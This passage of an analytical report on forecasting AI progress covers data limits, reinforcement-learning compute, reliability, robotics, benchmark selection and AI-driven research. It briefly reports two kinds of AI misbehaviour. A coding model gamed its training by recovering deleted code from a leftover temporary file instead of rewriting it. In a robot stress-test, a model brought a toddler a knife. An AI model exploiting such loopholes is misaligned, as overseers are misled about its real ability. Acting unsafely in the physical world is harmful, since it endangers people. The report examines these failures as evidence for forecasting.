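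Labs pay experts for small amounts of material that the web lacks. Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that doctors, lawyers and finance professionals design tasks, write model solutions and set out how to grade answers. Surge, one of the largest suppliers of this work, had annual revenue of close to $1 billion, while OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Labs could afford much more expert work, but finding and managing qualified people takes time.

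### Task environments for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs little new text, but it needs many tasks whose results can be scored reliably. The model attempts these tasks in software called an environment, such as a copy of a shopping website or a programming project with automatic tests.

Copying a website costs about $20,000, according to Kourabi and Patel, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of copies. Buying 500 would cost only $10 million, and a lab can reuse them for later models. More than 35 companies sell environments, and most of them have fewer than 20 employees.

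Programming tasks are easier to produce automatically. SWE-rebench, a collection of such tasks, started with 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub. It kept only those that made at least one failing test pass and met other conditions, and it used a language model to work out how to install each project. This left 21,336 tasks, or about 5%. Developers can add more by having a model put bugs into working code. The supply of programming tasks therefore depends increasingly on compute and less on labour.

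This method fails for work whose quality can't be tested. A company can build a realistic copy of an accounting program fairly cheaply, but an expert still has to decide what counts as good advice to a client. Models can write some of the grading instructions, but as of January 2026 labs still relied mostly on people to write them.

### Has the limit slowed progress yet?

Overall AI capability shows no sign of a data shortage. It has improved faster since reasoning models appeared, even though the supply of web text hardly grew. However, much of that progress came from RL and inference compute, which need little new human text. Kourabi and Patel report that for 18 months OpenAI built its main models, from o1 to GPT-5, on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o. *Slowdown After 2028* says that o3 probably used a newer one, GPT-4.1. In either case, fast overall progress doesn't show that pre-training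 was still improving quickly. Kourabi and Patel also report that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google made significant gains from larger pre-training runs over the same period, which is better evidence against a shortage.

### What earlier warnings got wrong

In the 2022 version of their study, Villalobos and colleagues predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. In April 2024, Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast* described a Stanford report that still predicted companies would run out within months, while Epoch AI was already revising its estimate to five or six years.

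The revision came from a higher estimate of the supply of text. The first study had estimated the stock of high-quality text at 10 trillion tokens. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could be better training material than books and scientific papers, and that training on the same text several times could be useful. These findings raised the estimate 30-fold, to 300 trillion. When demand grows 2.4-fold a year, a 30-fold larger stock lasts about four years longer, which is how far the median date moved.

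The early warnings therefore greatly underestimated the amount of usable text, but were only a few years off on the date. Another error of the same size would move the median from 2028 to about 2032. The missed date is a reason to expect developers to find more usable data than current estimates assume, but it is weak evidence that they will never run short. The 2024 forecast has not failed, because the period it covers has only just begun.

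Forecasters should also avoid counting the limits on compute and data as two full, separate slowdowns, because slower growth in compute would make the existing text last longer. The need for text grows about 2.2-fold a year if compute grows fivefold, but only 1.6-fold if compute grows 2.5-fold.

Even after developers have used all the text, they can keep making models larger. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could eventually improve models as much as 100 times more compute would with enough data, before the gains level off. A forecaster might reasonably expect pre-training to contribute less from about 2028, especially in subjects with little text and no automatic way to check answers. But a forecast that progress will stop when the text runs out would probably be too low, as were those of the 2022 tournament participants who thought a shortage of text would keep GPT-4 small.

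## Is reinforcement learning a lasting driver or a one-time gain?

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs little new text, so a shortage of data would not hold it back much. It does need compute, and from 2024 the compute labs used for RL grew far faster than their total training compute. That cannot last, because RL is part of the total. If RL caused the faster progress since September 2024, forecasters need to know whether that pace will continue once RL compute stops growing faster than the total.

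### A very small start

OpenAI's o3 used ten times as much RL compute as o1, released four months earlier. A lab can afford such a jump when RL is cheap compared with pre-training. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* puts the cost of the RL stage of DeepSeek-R1, a model with scores close to o1's, at about $1 million, while leading labs often spent tens of millions on pre-training a single model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million on RL instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains.

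In May 2025 Josh You worked out where this would lead, in Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*. If RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up with the total compute of the largest training runs, perhaps within a year. After that it could grow only as fast as the total, which You put at about fourfold a year. The time to catch up is

years = log(gap) ÷ (log(yearly growth of RL) − log(yearly growth of the total))

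Tenfold growth every four months is 1,000-fold growth a year. If the total grows fourfold a year, RL grows 250 times as much. RL would catch up with the total in about 10 months if it started at a hundredth of it, or about 15 months if it started at a thousandth.

Josh You thought progress in reasoning models might slow at that point too, but not necessarily, since better data and algorithms might have produced most of the gains. Progress could also slow earlier if developers ran out of suitable problems.

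Few developers disclose how much compute they use for RL. Josh You collected estimates for several models, and *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) gives a figure for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1 trained only with RL. In a launch video, xAI showed how Grok 4's training compute was split between pretraining and RL. The most recent disclosure is in *Introducing Composer 1.5*, Cursor's post about a model for its coding tool.

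| Model | RL compute as a share of pre-training compute |
|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | Under 0.01% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | Under 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 20% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | About 100% |
| Composer 1.5 (Cursor) | Over 100% |

The two lowest figures are poor guides to the leading labs, because Microsoft and Nvidia first trained those models on reasoning generated by other models. The Composer figure covers all training after pre-training, not only RL.

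SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* reported in June 2025 that labs generally spent little on RL compared with pre-training. According to Kourabi and Patel, labs were intensely focused on increasing their RL spending by January 2026. Since then, the largest labs have probably started spending as much on RL as on pre-training, or nearly as much, but outsiders can't tell exactly when this happened.

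### What OpenAI's charts imply

The most detailed argument that RL's gains will run out is Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, from November 2025. Ord, a researcher at Oxford, started with two charts that OpenAI published with o1. One shows how scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for high-school students, rose with RL compute, and the other shows how they rose with inference compute. Each chart plots compute on a logarithmic scale, over a range of about a factor of 100.

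A 100-fold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to about 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The score rose about half as much for each tenfold increase in RL compute, so Ord concludes that RL compute must grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference compute.

That figure is rounded up. A rise of 33 points over two orders of magnitude is 16.5 points per order, so a 60-point gain would take 3.6 orders, or a factor of about 4,300. A later OpenAI chart shows the score rising from 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude of RL compute for o1 and o3. At that rate, 60 points would take a factor of about 7,400. This hardly changes the argument, because the same gain still takes nearly twice as many orders of magnitude of RL compute as of inference compute.

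Ord also compared models at different lengths of reasoning. If 10,000-fold more RL is worth 100-fold more inference, then tenfold more RL should be worth about threefold more inference. As expected, o3 matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3 on tests of programming and science. This comparison is weaker evidence because OpenAI has not disclosed how much RL it used for GPT-5, and Ord infers a tenfold increase partly from the result.

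RL also allows a model to make good use of much longer reasoning. Ord compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the earlier model it probably came from. The reasoning model did only slightly better with the same number of tokens, and most of its advantage came from using about 30 times as many. Unlike the one-time cost of RL training, the cost of those extra tokens recurs whenever someone uses the model.

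RL's poor returns may be partly due to how little feedback it provides. A pass-or-fail task gives at most one bit of information per attempt, and less unless the model is equally likely to pass or fail. In Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Ord points out that an attempt at a very hard task may run to over a million tokens, whereas pre-training gives the model feedback on every token. He estimates that RL on such tasks provides about a millionth as much information per operation as pre-training.

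Developers can make the feedback more detailed, so that the model learns which step was wrong and not just whether the whole attempt succeeded. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, when the company's model tries to use a tool that isn't available, Cursor inserts a reminder of the available tools just before the mistake and calculates what the model would probably have written with that reminder. It then trains the model to write the same thing without the reminder.

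### The cost of another tenfold increase

RL was a bargain while it was small. Let r be RL compute divided by pre-training compute. If a lab increases RL tenfold and leaves pre-training unchanged, its total training compute grows by a factor of

(1 + 10r) ÷ (1 + r)

When RL uses as much compute as pre-training, r is 1. If RL then grows tenfold and pre-training stays the same, the total rises from 2 units to 11, a factor of 5.5. The last two columns show how long total training compute takes to grow by each factor at its recent rate and at half that rate.

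| RL as a share of pre-training, before the increase | Growth in total training compute | Time needed at 5-fold growth a year | Time needed at 2.5-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09-fold | 1 month | 1 month |
| 10% | 1.8-fold | 4 months | 8 months |
| 100% | 5.5-fold | 13 months | 22 months |
| 1,000% | 9.2-fold | 17 months | 29 months |

A tenfold increase in RL compute that once took four months would therefore take over a year starting from parity, even if a lab put all its new training compute into RL. If compute growth halved, it would take nearly two years, so RL cannot make up for a compute slowdown after parity.

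Scaling up RL adds relatively little to total training compute while RL is still a small share of it, as Composer 1.5 illustrates. Cursor increased RL 20-fold on the same pre-trained model. If RL used about 5% as much compute as pre-training before the increase and 100% afterwards, total training compute did not quite double. Another 20-fold increase in RL would multiply total training compute by 10.5.

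Ord also estimates how much RL compute would have to grow to match the gain from one GPT generation to the next. Two earlier studies suggest that the 100-fold increase in pre-training compute between generations up to GPT-4 is worth about as much as 1,000 times more inference compute. Ord doubles the orders of magnitude to get a millionfold increase for RL. He thinks labs had already achieved an increase of that size by late 2025 while at most doubling their training costs, but that they can't repeat it. He calculates that another millionfold increase for a model like Grok 4 would take five new data centres for every chip xAI used and five years of the world's electricity production.

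The millionfold figure depends on several rough conversions, each based on different models and tasks, so it could easily be wrong by orders of magnitude. The factor of 5.5 is much harder to dispute because it is simple arithmetic.

### Better recipes and higher ceilings

In February 2026, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replied that the evidence on RL's returns is thin because it comes from a few points on charts whose compute figures OpenAI had removed. Ord had found a version with relative figures, which partly answers this objection, but nobody outside OpenAI knows what else changed during those runs.

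Epoch AI also argues that OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was a small part of the cost. Better algorithms and more varied tasks have probably made RL compute more productive since. The reply cites experiments by Khatri and colleagues, in which the best method gained more than twice as much from each tenfold increase in compute as a common older one.

These experiments used over 400,000 hours of chip time. The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems and set aside 1,000 of them to test it. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to each method's results:

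R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R is the share of test attempts that succeed after training with compute C, and R₀ is the share before training. A is the ceiling that the success rate approaches as compute increases. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the gain from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, the model has made 91% of that gain at ten times C_mid and 99% at a hundred times C_mid.

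Ord notes that the straight lines in OpenAI's charts are probably the middle of such a curve. If so, extending them overstates how well RL will do near the ceiling. But A is the ceiling only for a particular model, set of problems and training method, and developers can change all three.

Some changes helped the model approach the same ceiling faster. For example, having some chips generate new attempts while others updated the model sped up training, mostly by reducing idle time. Other changes raised the ceiling (A), such as calculating the model's final layer with more precise numbers, which raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger model also had a higher ceiling. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings, so a lab that chose its method from short runs alone could pick the wrong one.

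Khatri and colleagues' curves predicted results accurately within the range they tested. One curve, fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, closely matched the results up to 100,000. That is only a doubling of compute, though, and Epoch AI notes that these runs were much smaller than those for o1 and o3. The experiments are better evidence that developers can improve RL than that the gains will continue through several more tenfold increases in compute.

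Longer runs at other companies have not yet levelled off. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports that performance rose steadily with the logarithm of compute over thousands of training steps, starting from a model that had never seen examples of AI reasoning. But this is the same relationship that Ord found in OpenAI's charts, in which each further gain of the same size requires multiplying compute.

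Cursor reached a different limit when Composer 2.5 began to solve most of its training problems. A model learns very little from problems it always solves, so Cursor selected and created harder ones during the run, using 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In one type of task, one model deletes a feature from a working program, and the model in training must rebuild it so that the original tests pass. This works well for programming, but the model also found unintended solutions, in one case recovering deleted code from a leftover temporary file instead of rewriting it.

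### Paying for longer thinking

If RL becomes too expensive to increase quickly, labs can still let models think for longer. Ord considers this the main kind of scaling that remains. He doubts it will sustain the same progress, because it raises the cost of every use and gives a model more time without making it more intelligent.

Epoch AI agrees that increasing inference compute often raises scores more efficiently than increasing RL. But it points out that RL also lets models do tasks they previously could not do with any amount of thinking, including many of METR's. Hard tasks often require many steps, so outputs are longer partly because models are attempting harder work.

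The cost of a given capability also falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on the FrontierMath benchmark. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that costs fall 5- to 10-fold a year overall. At the upper rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports a newer finding that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than for any earlier transformative technology.

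Epoch AI acknowledges that the estimate may be too high for practical work, because small models that learn from larger ones do especially well on benchmarks but tend to be less robust. Models below a certain size may also be unable to act as capable agents.

Falling prices count against Ord's worry that today's capabilities will stay expensive. They matter less for forecasts of the best available system, because they measure how cheaper systems catch up. The strongest models still use a lot of inference compute. In *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, O'Shei (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and cost $26.54 per task on tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. It produced almost four times as many tokens as the median competing system.

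Such a model may still be cheap compared with a person. Greenblatt has argued that the more useful comparison is with the cost of having a human do the same task. An hour of professional work often costs more than $26.54. Prices of frontier models can also fall. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 is considerably cheaper per token than Fable 5.1 and up to 30% faster.

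The supply of chips may be a tighter limit than customers' budgets. If each task takes ten times as much computation, a data centre can complete only a tenth as many tasks. Labs can more easily supply that computation for a benchmark run than for millions of users, so forecasts of the best benchmark score may remain accurate, or too low, for some time after affordable capability begins to fall behind.

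### Did progress slow in 2026?

In February 2026 a writer on LessWrong expected the growth of METR's time horizons to slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL made up a sizable share of compute spending. In one possible path the writer showed, the doubling time rose from 3.5 months back to seven by the end of 2026. The writer also thought progress might speed up instead.

The slowdown has not appeared in that measure so far, since the doubling time reported in November was 3.6 months. The forecast could still prove right in 2027.

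Results on the Epoch Capabilities Index are similar. The best model in November 2025, from Google, scored 153, so Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year implied a top score of about 166 by late October 2026. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were slightly ahead.

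Then Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 in November. Scores shift slightly as new results come in, and Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* lists the best score as 173. The top score rose by 20 or 21 points in a year, about one and a half times the trend. Much of the excess comes from one strong release, so this is weak evidence of faster growth but fairly good evidence against a sharp slowdown.

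Anthropic's unreleased work shows no slowdown either. Lifland (2026) notes in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* that an internal model scored 186.3 on the company's own capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2. A commenter calculated that this increase was in line with the pace of Anthropic's previous releases.

By Ord's figures, each tenfold increase in RL compute added about 15 points on AIME. At o3's pace of tenfold every four months, RL would add 45 points a year, but at fivefold growth a year it would add only about 10. If RL compute were the only source of progress and its share had converged by early 2026, improvement should have slowed by about three-quarters. Neither the index nor time horizons showed a slowdown like that.

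This refutes the simplest version of the argument, in which progress falls back soon after RL loses its head start, but not the version from Ord, who thought another 10- or 100-fold increase in RL might still produce "another jump or two". The leading labs may have been making those increases during 2026. More inference compute could also have kept scores rising, as Ord's argument implies.

Other sources of progress probably contributed too, including better pre-training, which also makes RL more effective. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush reports that models that predicted text better before RL also performed better after it. Cursor is now training a much larger model with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. However, a commenter on Lifland's post infers from Anthropic's data that Claude Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 shared the same pre-training. If so, any improvement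 between them came from later stages such as RL.

The index is also a limited test of RL, because fast progress in one area can mask slow progress in another. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics part of the index but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), neither of the two highest-scoring models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

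Even if RL's extra growth ends in 2027, what it has already added will remain. Two years of 3.5-month doublings make time horizons about 11 times as long as two years of seven-month doublings would. A forecaster who expected the boost to fade quickly and kept using the pre-2024 trend line would still be too low by that factor after growth returned to its old rate. Extending the 3.5-month trend beyond that point would make forecasts too high by a factor of about 3.3 after one year. The best forecast would apply the old growth rate to the higher level, but forecasters would need to recognise the change while it was happening.

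## Are the capabilities AI still lacks harder to reach?

AI progress could also slow because the remaining capabilities are harder, even if compute, algorithms, data and RL kept improving at today's pace. According to this argument, developers reach the easy capabilities first, so each unit of compute will add less progress over time. Anyone who extended today's trends would then start to overestimate progress.

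### What would count as harder?

We can define the difficulty of a capability as the effective compute developers need to reach a set level of it, such as 80% on a particular test. As in Cotra's model, the wait between two successive levels depends on the ratio of the second level's compute requirement to the first's, and on how fast effective compute grows. If it grows 12-fold a year, a level that needs 100 times as much as the last one takes 1.9 years to reach, and one that needs 1,000 times as much takes 2.8 years.

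Later capabilities have always taken more compute than earlier ones, yet time horizons kept doubling because effective compute also grew exponentially. The higher compute requirement therefore isn't enough to support the argument. Progress slows only if the ratio R₂ ÷ R₁ rises from one step to the next, and forecasters who extend a trend have already allowed for the ratio they have seen so far.

If the ratio were rising, AI would take longer to get from one preset level to the next, even with inputs growing as fast as before. Instead, time horizons have been doubling faster. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, a seven-month doubling takes about a fourfold increase in effective compute, while a 3.6-month doubling takes only about a twofold increase. This fall is probably overstated, because the 12-fold figure leaves out some of the recent gains from RL and inference compute. Researchers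 also can't observe effective compute directly. They infer algorithmic efficiency from performance, so if tasks became harder, algorithms might appear to be improving more slowly.

The Llama and Qwen comparison avoids this problem because it held algorithms nearly fixed. Its results flatten slightly at the top end, which is weak evidence that difficulty is rising.

### Work that is hard to check

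The best evidence that some of the remaining work is harder comes from *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published in early 2026 by Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Its author estimated that on software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas, AI's 50% time horizon was about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. The author had previously expected it to be about 4 times as long. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, the author estimated that the horizon was a third to half as long as on METR's.

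AI does so well on checkable software because it can write tests, run its program against them, fix what fails and repeat. A bad decision rarely ruins the project because the tests expose it. This explanation fits the lack of acceleration on WeirdML V2, which allows only five attempts.

Checkable tasks are also easier to use in RL, but the author thinks this matters less. Some tasks are easy for a developer to score during training but hard for the model to check while it works. The author thinks AI's performance on these is much closer to its performance on hard-to-check tasks than on easy-to-check ones. If so, giving models more RL tasks with reliable scores would not close most of the gap between the two.

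The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) similarly argues that today's reasoning models can automate a field only if they already know enough about it and can get exact feedback on whether an answer is right. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) was impressed by OpenAI's model but expected it to do best where answers can be checked and to have many problems with open-ended work.

If time horizons on METR's tasks double every 3.6 months, they will increase 20-fold, to the present level for checkable software, in only about 16 months. But the lag will be longer for abilities that improve more slowly. Redwood's author thinks AI has poor judgement in many fields, and that its judgement is improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to carry out tasks. Judgement may depend mostly on pre-training, where the author guesses that progress is two to three times slower than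 in AI overall. With a doubling time of nine months, a 20-fold increase would take more than three years.

### Getting it right every time

AI can often do a task long before people can rely on it to do so. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with it than with text.

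Much of that drop is arithmetic. If four independent answers are each 97% likely to be right, all four will be right only 89% of the time. The lower score therefore reflects a stricter standard more than a separate weakness, though that standard is the relevant one for work that nobody will check.

METR's success curve gives a rough idea of how far reliability lags. If H is the 50% time horizon, the horizon at a success rate p is

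H × ((1 − p) ÷ p)^(1/β)

where β is the steepness of the curve. If horizons at 80% success are five times shorter than at 50%, the middle of METR's range, β is about 0.86, and we can calculate the rest.

| Success rate | Horizon is shorter than at 50% by a factor of | Lag if horizons double every 3.6 months | Lag if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 8 months | 16 months |
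| 90% | 13 | 13 months | 26 months |
| 99% | about 200 | 28 months | 54 months |

In this model, AI reaches a given time horizon later at high reliability, but the horizon grows just as fast. The 99% row extrapolates well beyond what METR has measured, so it could be far off. The lag seems much longer on Redwood's checkable software tasks. As of March 2026, the author put the 50% horizon on those tasks at between a month and several years, but expected the 90% horizon to be closer to hours or days.

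Retrying may not help much with long tasks. Redwood Research notes that a 50% success rate mostly means that a model can do some tasks and not others, rather than that it fails at random. On the simple questions, failures seem to be mostly random, since the five best models got every group of related questions right at least some of the time.

### Robots

AI is further behind on physical tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes.

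*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models on the same everyday situations, both as written descriptions and as simulations in which the model controlled a robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written versions, but they often misunderstood their surroundings in the simulations. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so these rates are not typical.

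They also collected decades of predictions about household robots, most of which were too optimistic. In 1983 a Wall Street analyst thought a real market for personal robots was ten years away, and in 2005 a South Korean minister expected a robot in every Korean household by 2020. Forecasters can therefore underestimate AI in general while overestimating one part of it for a long time.

But robots have recently improved much faster. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the best robot-control system's odds of beating an older one called π0. The odds rose 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026 and more than ninefold in the next three months. The latest odds are 104 to 1, so a ninefold rise is equivalent to winning about 99% of comparisons instead of 92%, which is only a modest gain. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of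 the time also rose quickly, from 17% to 25% in a year and then to 43% in three months.

General-purpose language models now rank first and second in Playground's index, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. So part of what made robotics hard may have been a lack of general ability, which developers were already improving for other reasons. Most tasks on real robots are still unsolved, and three months is a short period. But language models are also doing well with physical robot arms. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the three best models scored between 75 and 79 on a test the firm had previewed a month earlier. The firm was already adding harder tasks.

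### Hard tests that fell quickly

If the remaining capabilities were much harder to reach, tests built from tasks AI fails at should stay difficult for it for a long time. ARC-AGI-3, one such test, did not. It consists of short puzzle games on a coloured grid. Players get no instructions or stated goal and must work out the rules themselves. The designers kept only games that at least two of ten ordinary people could finish on their first encounter.

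Scores depend on efficiency as well as success. For each level a model completes,

score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)²

with a small bonus allowed for beating the human baseline. Later levels count for more. The table combines scores from the benchmark's launch with those in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the 100% comes from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and the other figure from Mowshowitz.

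| Date in 2026 | Best model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the developer's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. The rise in scores is remarkable, but it exaggerates how suddenly the ability appeared. Because the scoring squares the ratio of human actions to model actions, a model that finishes every level with five times as many actions as a person scores only 4%. The score would therefore have shown little progress until models were nearly as efficient as people.

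The test setup also caused part of the difficulty. The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the adapted setup preserves its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarising long histories tripled the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. On one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the standard setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with both settings enabled.

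Progress in mathematics has been similarly surprising. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began LEAP, a regular survey whose panel includes leading computer scientists, economists and AI company staff. Only 23% of the experts predicted that AI would saturate the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2030. In September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest part.

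The LEAP experts also gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are seven mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. In November, AI helped prove another, the Riemann hypothesis. Kelly and colleagues mention the work on both among AI's recent gains.

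A 60% chance spread evenly over 15 years is about 6% a year, and most of the experts probably thought a solution was more likely in the later years. Two solutions within about 18 months are therefore strong evidence that their forecasts were too low, though the same advance in AI mathematics probably explains both.

Mathematicians had failed to solve these problems for decades, so how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. But a computer can check a formal proof line by line, which makes mathematics ideal for a system that learns from exact feedback. Although the results are strong evidence against the idea that AI generally masters hard tasks late, they barely weaken the narrower claim that it is late to master tasks that can't be easily checked.

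### How people choose the tests

Test designers often choose questions for their difficulty. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, the organisers tried each question on leading AI models and rejected any that a model could answer (University of Sydney, 2026). Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports that Google's Gemini 3 later scored 48.4%.

Some of the rise in scores on such a test can happen without any improvement in the models. Suppose a model answers a certain question correctly half the time. If it happens to fail when the organisers try it, they keep the question, and the same model will answer it correctly on half of its later attempts.

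This effect is probably large in Humanity's First Exam. Its designers kept a starting question if any of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. A question that every model answered correctly 97% of the time would still have had a 46% chance of being kept. The high scores a few months later are therefore weak evidence that models had overcome anything difficult. The problem barely affects ARC-AGI-3, because its designers based the games on what people could do, and models' first scores were close to zero on the whole set.

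Designers also need answers they can grade, so most benchmarks leave out work whose quality is hard to judge. This is probably the more important bias, because AI improves fastest on tasks that are easy to check. A forecaster who sees only benchmarks will tend to expect too much progress on other work.

Developers can also train models for a particular type of test. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that this happened, on purpose or by accident, with the two earlier ARC benchmarks. While solving one of their puzzles, Gemini 3 correctly used the benchmarks' system for matching numbers to colours, which its instructions did not mention. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation published only 25 easier games and deliberately made the private ones different. This makes such training less useful but does not rule it out.

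Lists of things AI can't do have the opposite bias. People remove each ability from the list once AI acquires it, so whatever remains always looks unusually hard. In March 2026, such a list could have included working out the rules of an unfamiliar game.

The fairest test would follow a random sample of real work, chosen in advance. There is little such evidence, and it conflicts. A Redwood author thought the gap between METR's tasks and randomly chosen work at AI companies was not growing quickly. But Naam's later figures for real work at OpenAI suggest that a similar gap was widening by autumn.

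### Learning on the job

People get better at a job over months, while a language model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends. Many people therefore consider continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience, one of the hardest capabilities AI still lacks.

Current systems compensate for this partly by taking notes. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, built a system that plays ARC-AGI-3 games by testing guesses about the rules in short bursts of actions. It saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files, which it can still read after its working memory fills up. It never changes the model's parameters in response to the test games. It scored 75.56 in a public competition after running a compressed open-weight model for nine hours on a single chip.

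So this kind of learning needs much less computing power than the early scores suggested. But Frieder designed the system for these puzzles and used several specialised techniques, so the result doesn't show that the same model could learn any new task this well.

The simulated humanoid test works in a similar way. Each model practises a task five times, then faces new rooms, lighting and task details with only the notes and code it wrote. This is closer to learning a job, but five attempts is still little practice. Most of the ARC games are also short, taking people a few minutes.

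Notes may work less well over a year of employment, when a person picks up many habits and exceptions that are hard to write down. But AI may not need human-like continual learning to do many of the tasks that seem to require it. Forecasters who assume these tasks require a breakthrough in how models update their parameters could easily predict dates that are too late.

### Judgement and long projects

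Redwood's author also gave AI systems some very large projects, including two pieces of software that would take people 3 to 30 years of work. After the author spent one or two hours writing instructions, the system completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on these two projects. It often chose poor priorities or decided too early that it had finished, and its code quality was low, but it could recover by continuing to test and improve the program.

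The same system made much less progress on an AI research problem where people had already found most of the easy improvements, achieving between a few days and a little over a week of human progress. It was bad at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue, so it spent most of its time on small adjustments. METR's staff saw a similar weakness when they asked models to design evaluations.

One person ran these trials with models from early 2026, and newer models are considerably stronger. The contrast is still informative because the setup was the same. An AI system that can work for months on a well-specified program may manage only a week's worth when progress depends on good ideas.

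However, long projects could become easier quite suddenly. If a system reliably notices and fixes its own mistakes, a project twice as long is hardly any harder, so each doubling of the time horizon takes less improvement than the last. Redwood's author thinks AI has already reached this stage for software that can be checked. Better judgement might extend this to other work, because it lets a model see that something is wrong without a test. Longer tasks would then become easier just after a forecaster had concluded that they were getting harder.

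Whole jobs usually require several abilities at once. Suppose a job requires five, and each has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. If the chances were independent, the chance of having all five by then would be only 3%. They are not independent, because better general models help with all five, so the true figure is probably between 3% and 50%. A forecaster who estimates when AI will be able to do the job by looking at the typical ability, or at the ones with good benchmarks, will tend to predict too early a date, even if progress on every ability continues at its present rate.

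## Could AI that speeds up AI research make forecasts too low again?

Much of AI research is software work that a program can check, which is the kind of work AI does best. Developers already use AI to write training code and run experiments. Faster research should produce better AI, which can then do more of the research. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, calls this the software feedback loop. A strong enough loop could speed up progress even if compute stopped growing. Forecasts that extend trends from years when people did nearly all the research would then be too low.

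### When would progress speed up by itself?

In the ideas production function, λ measures how much extra research input helps and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. The earlier version counted only experimental compute as an input. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord examines a version in which AI supplies the research labour:

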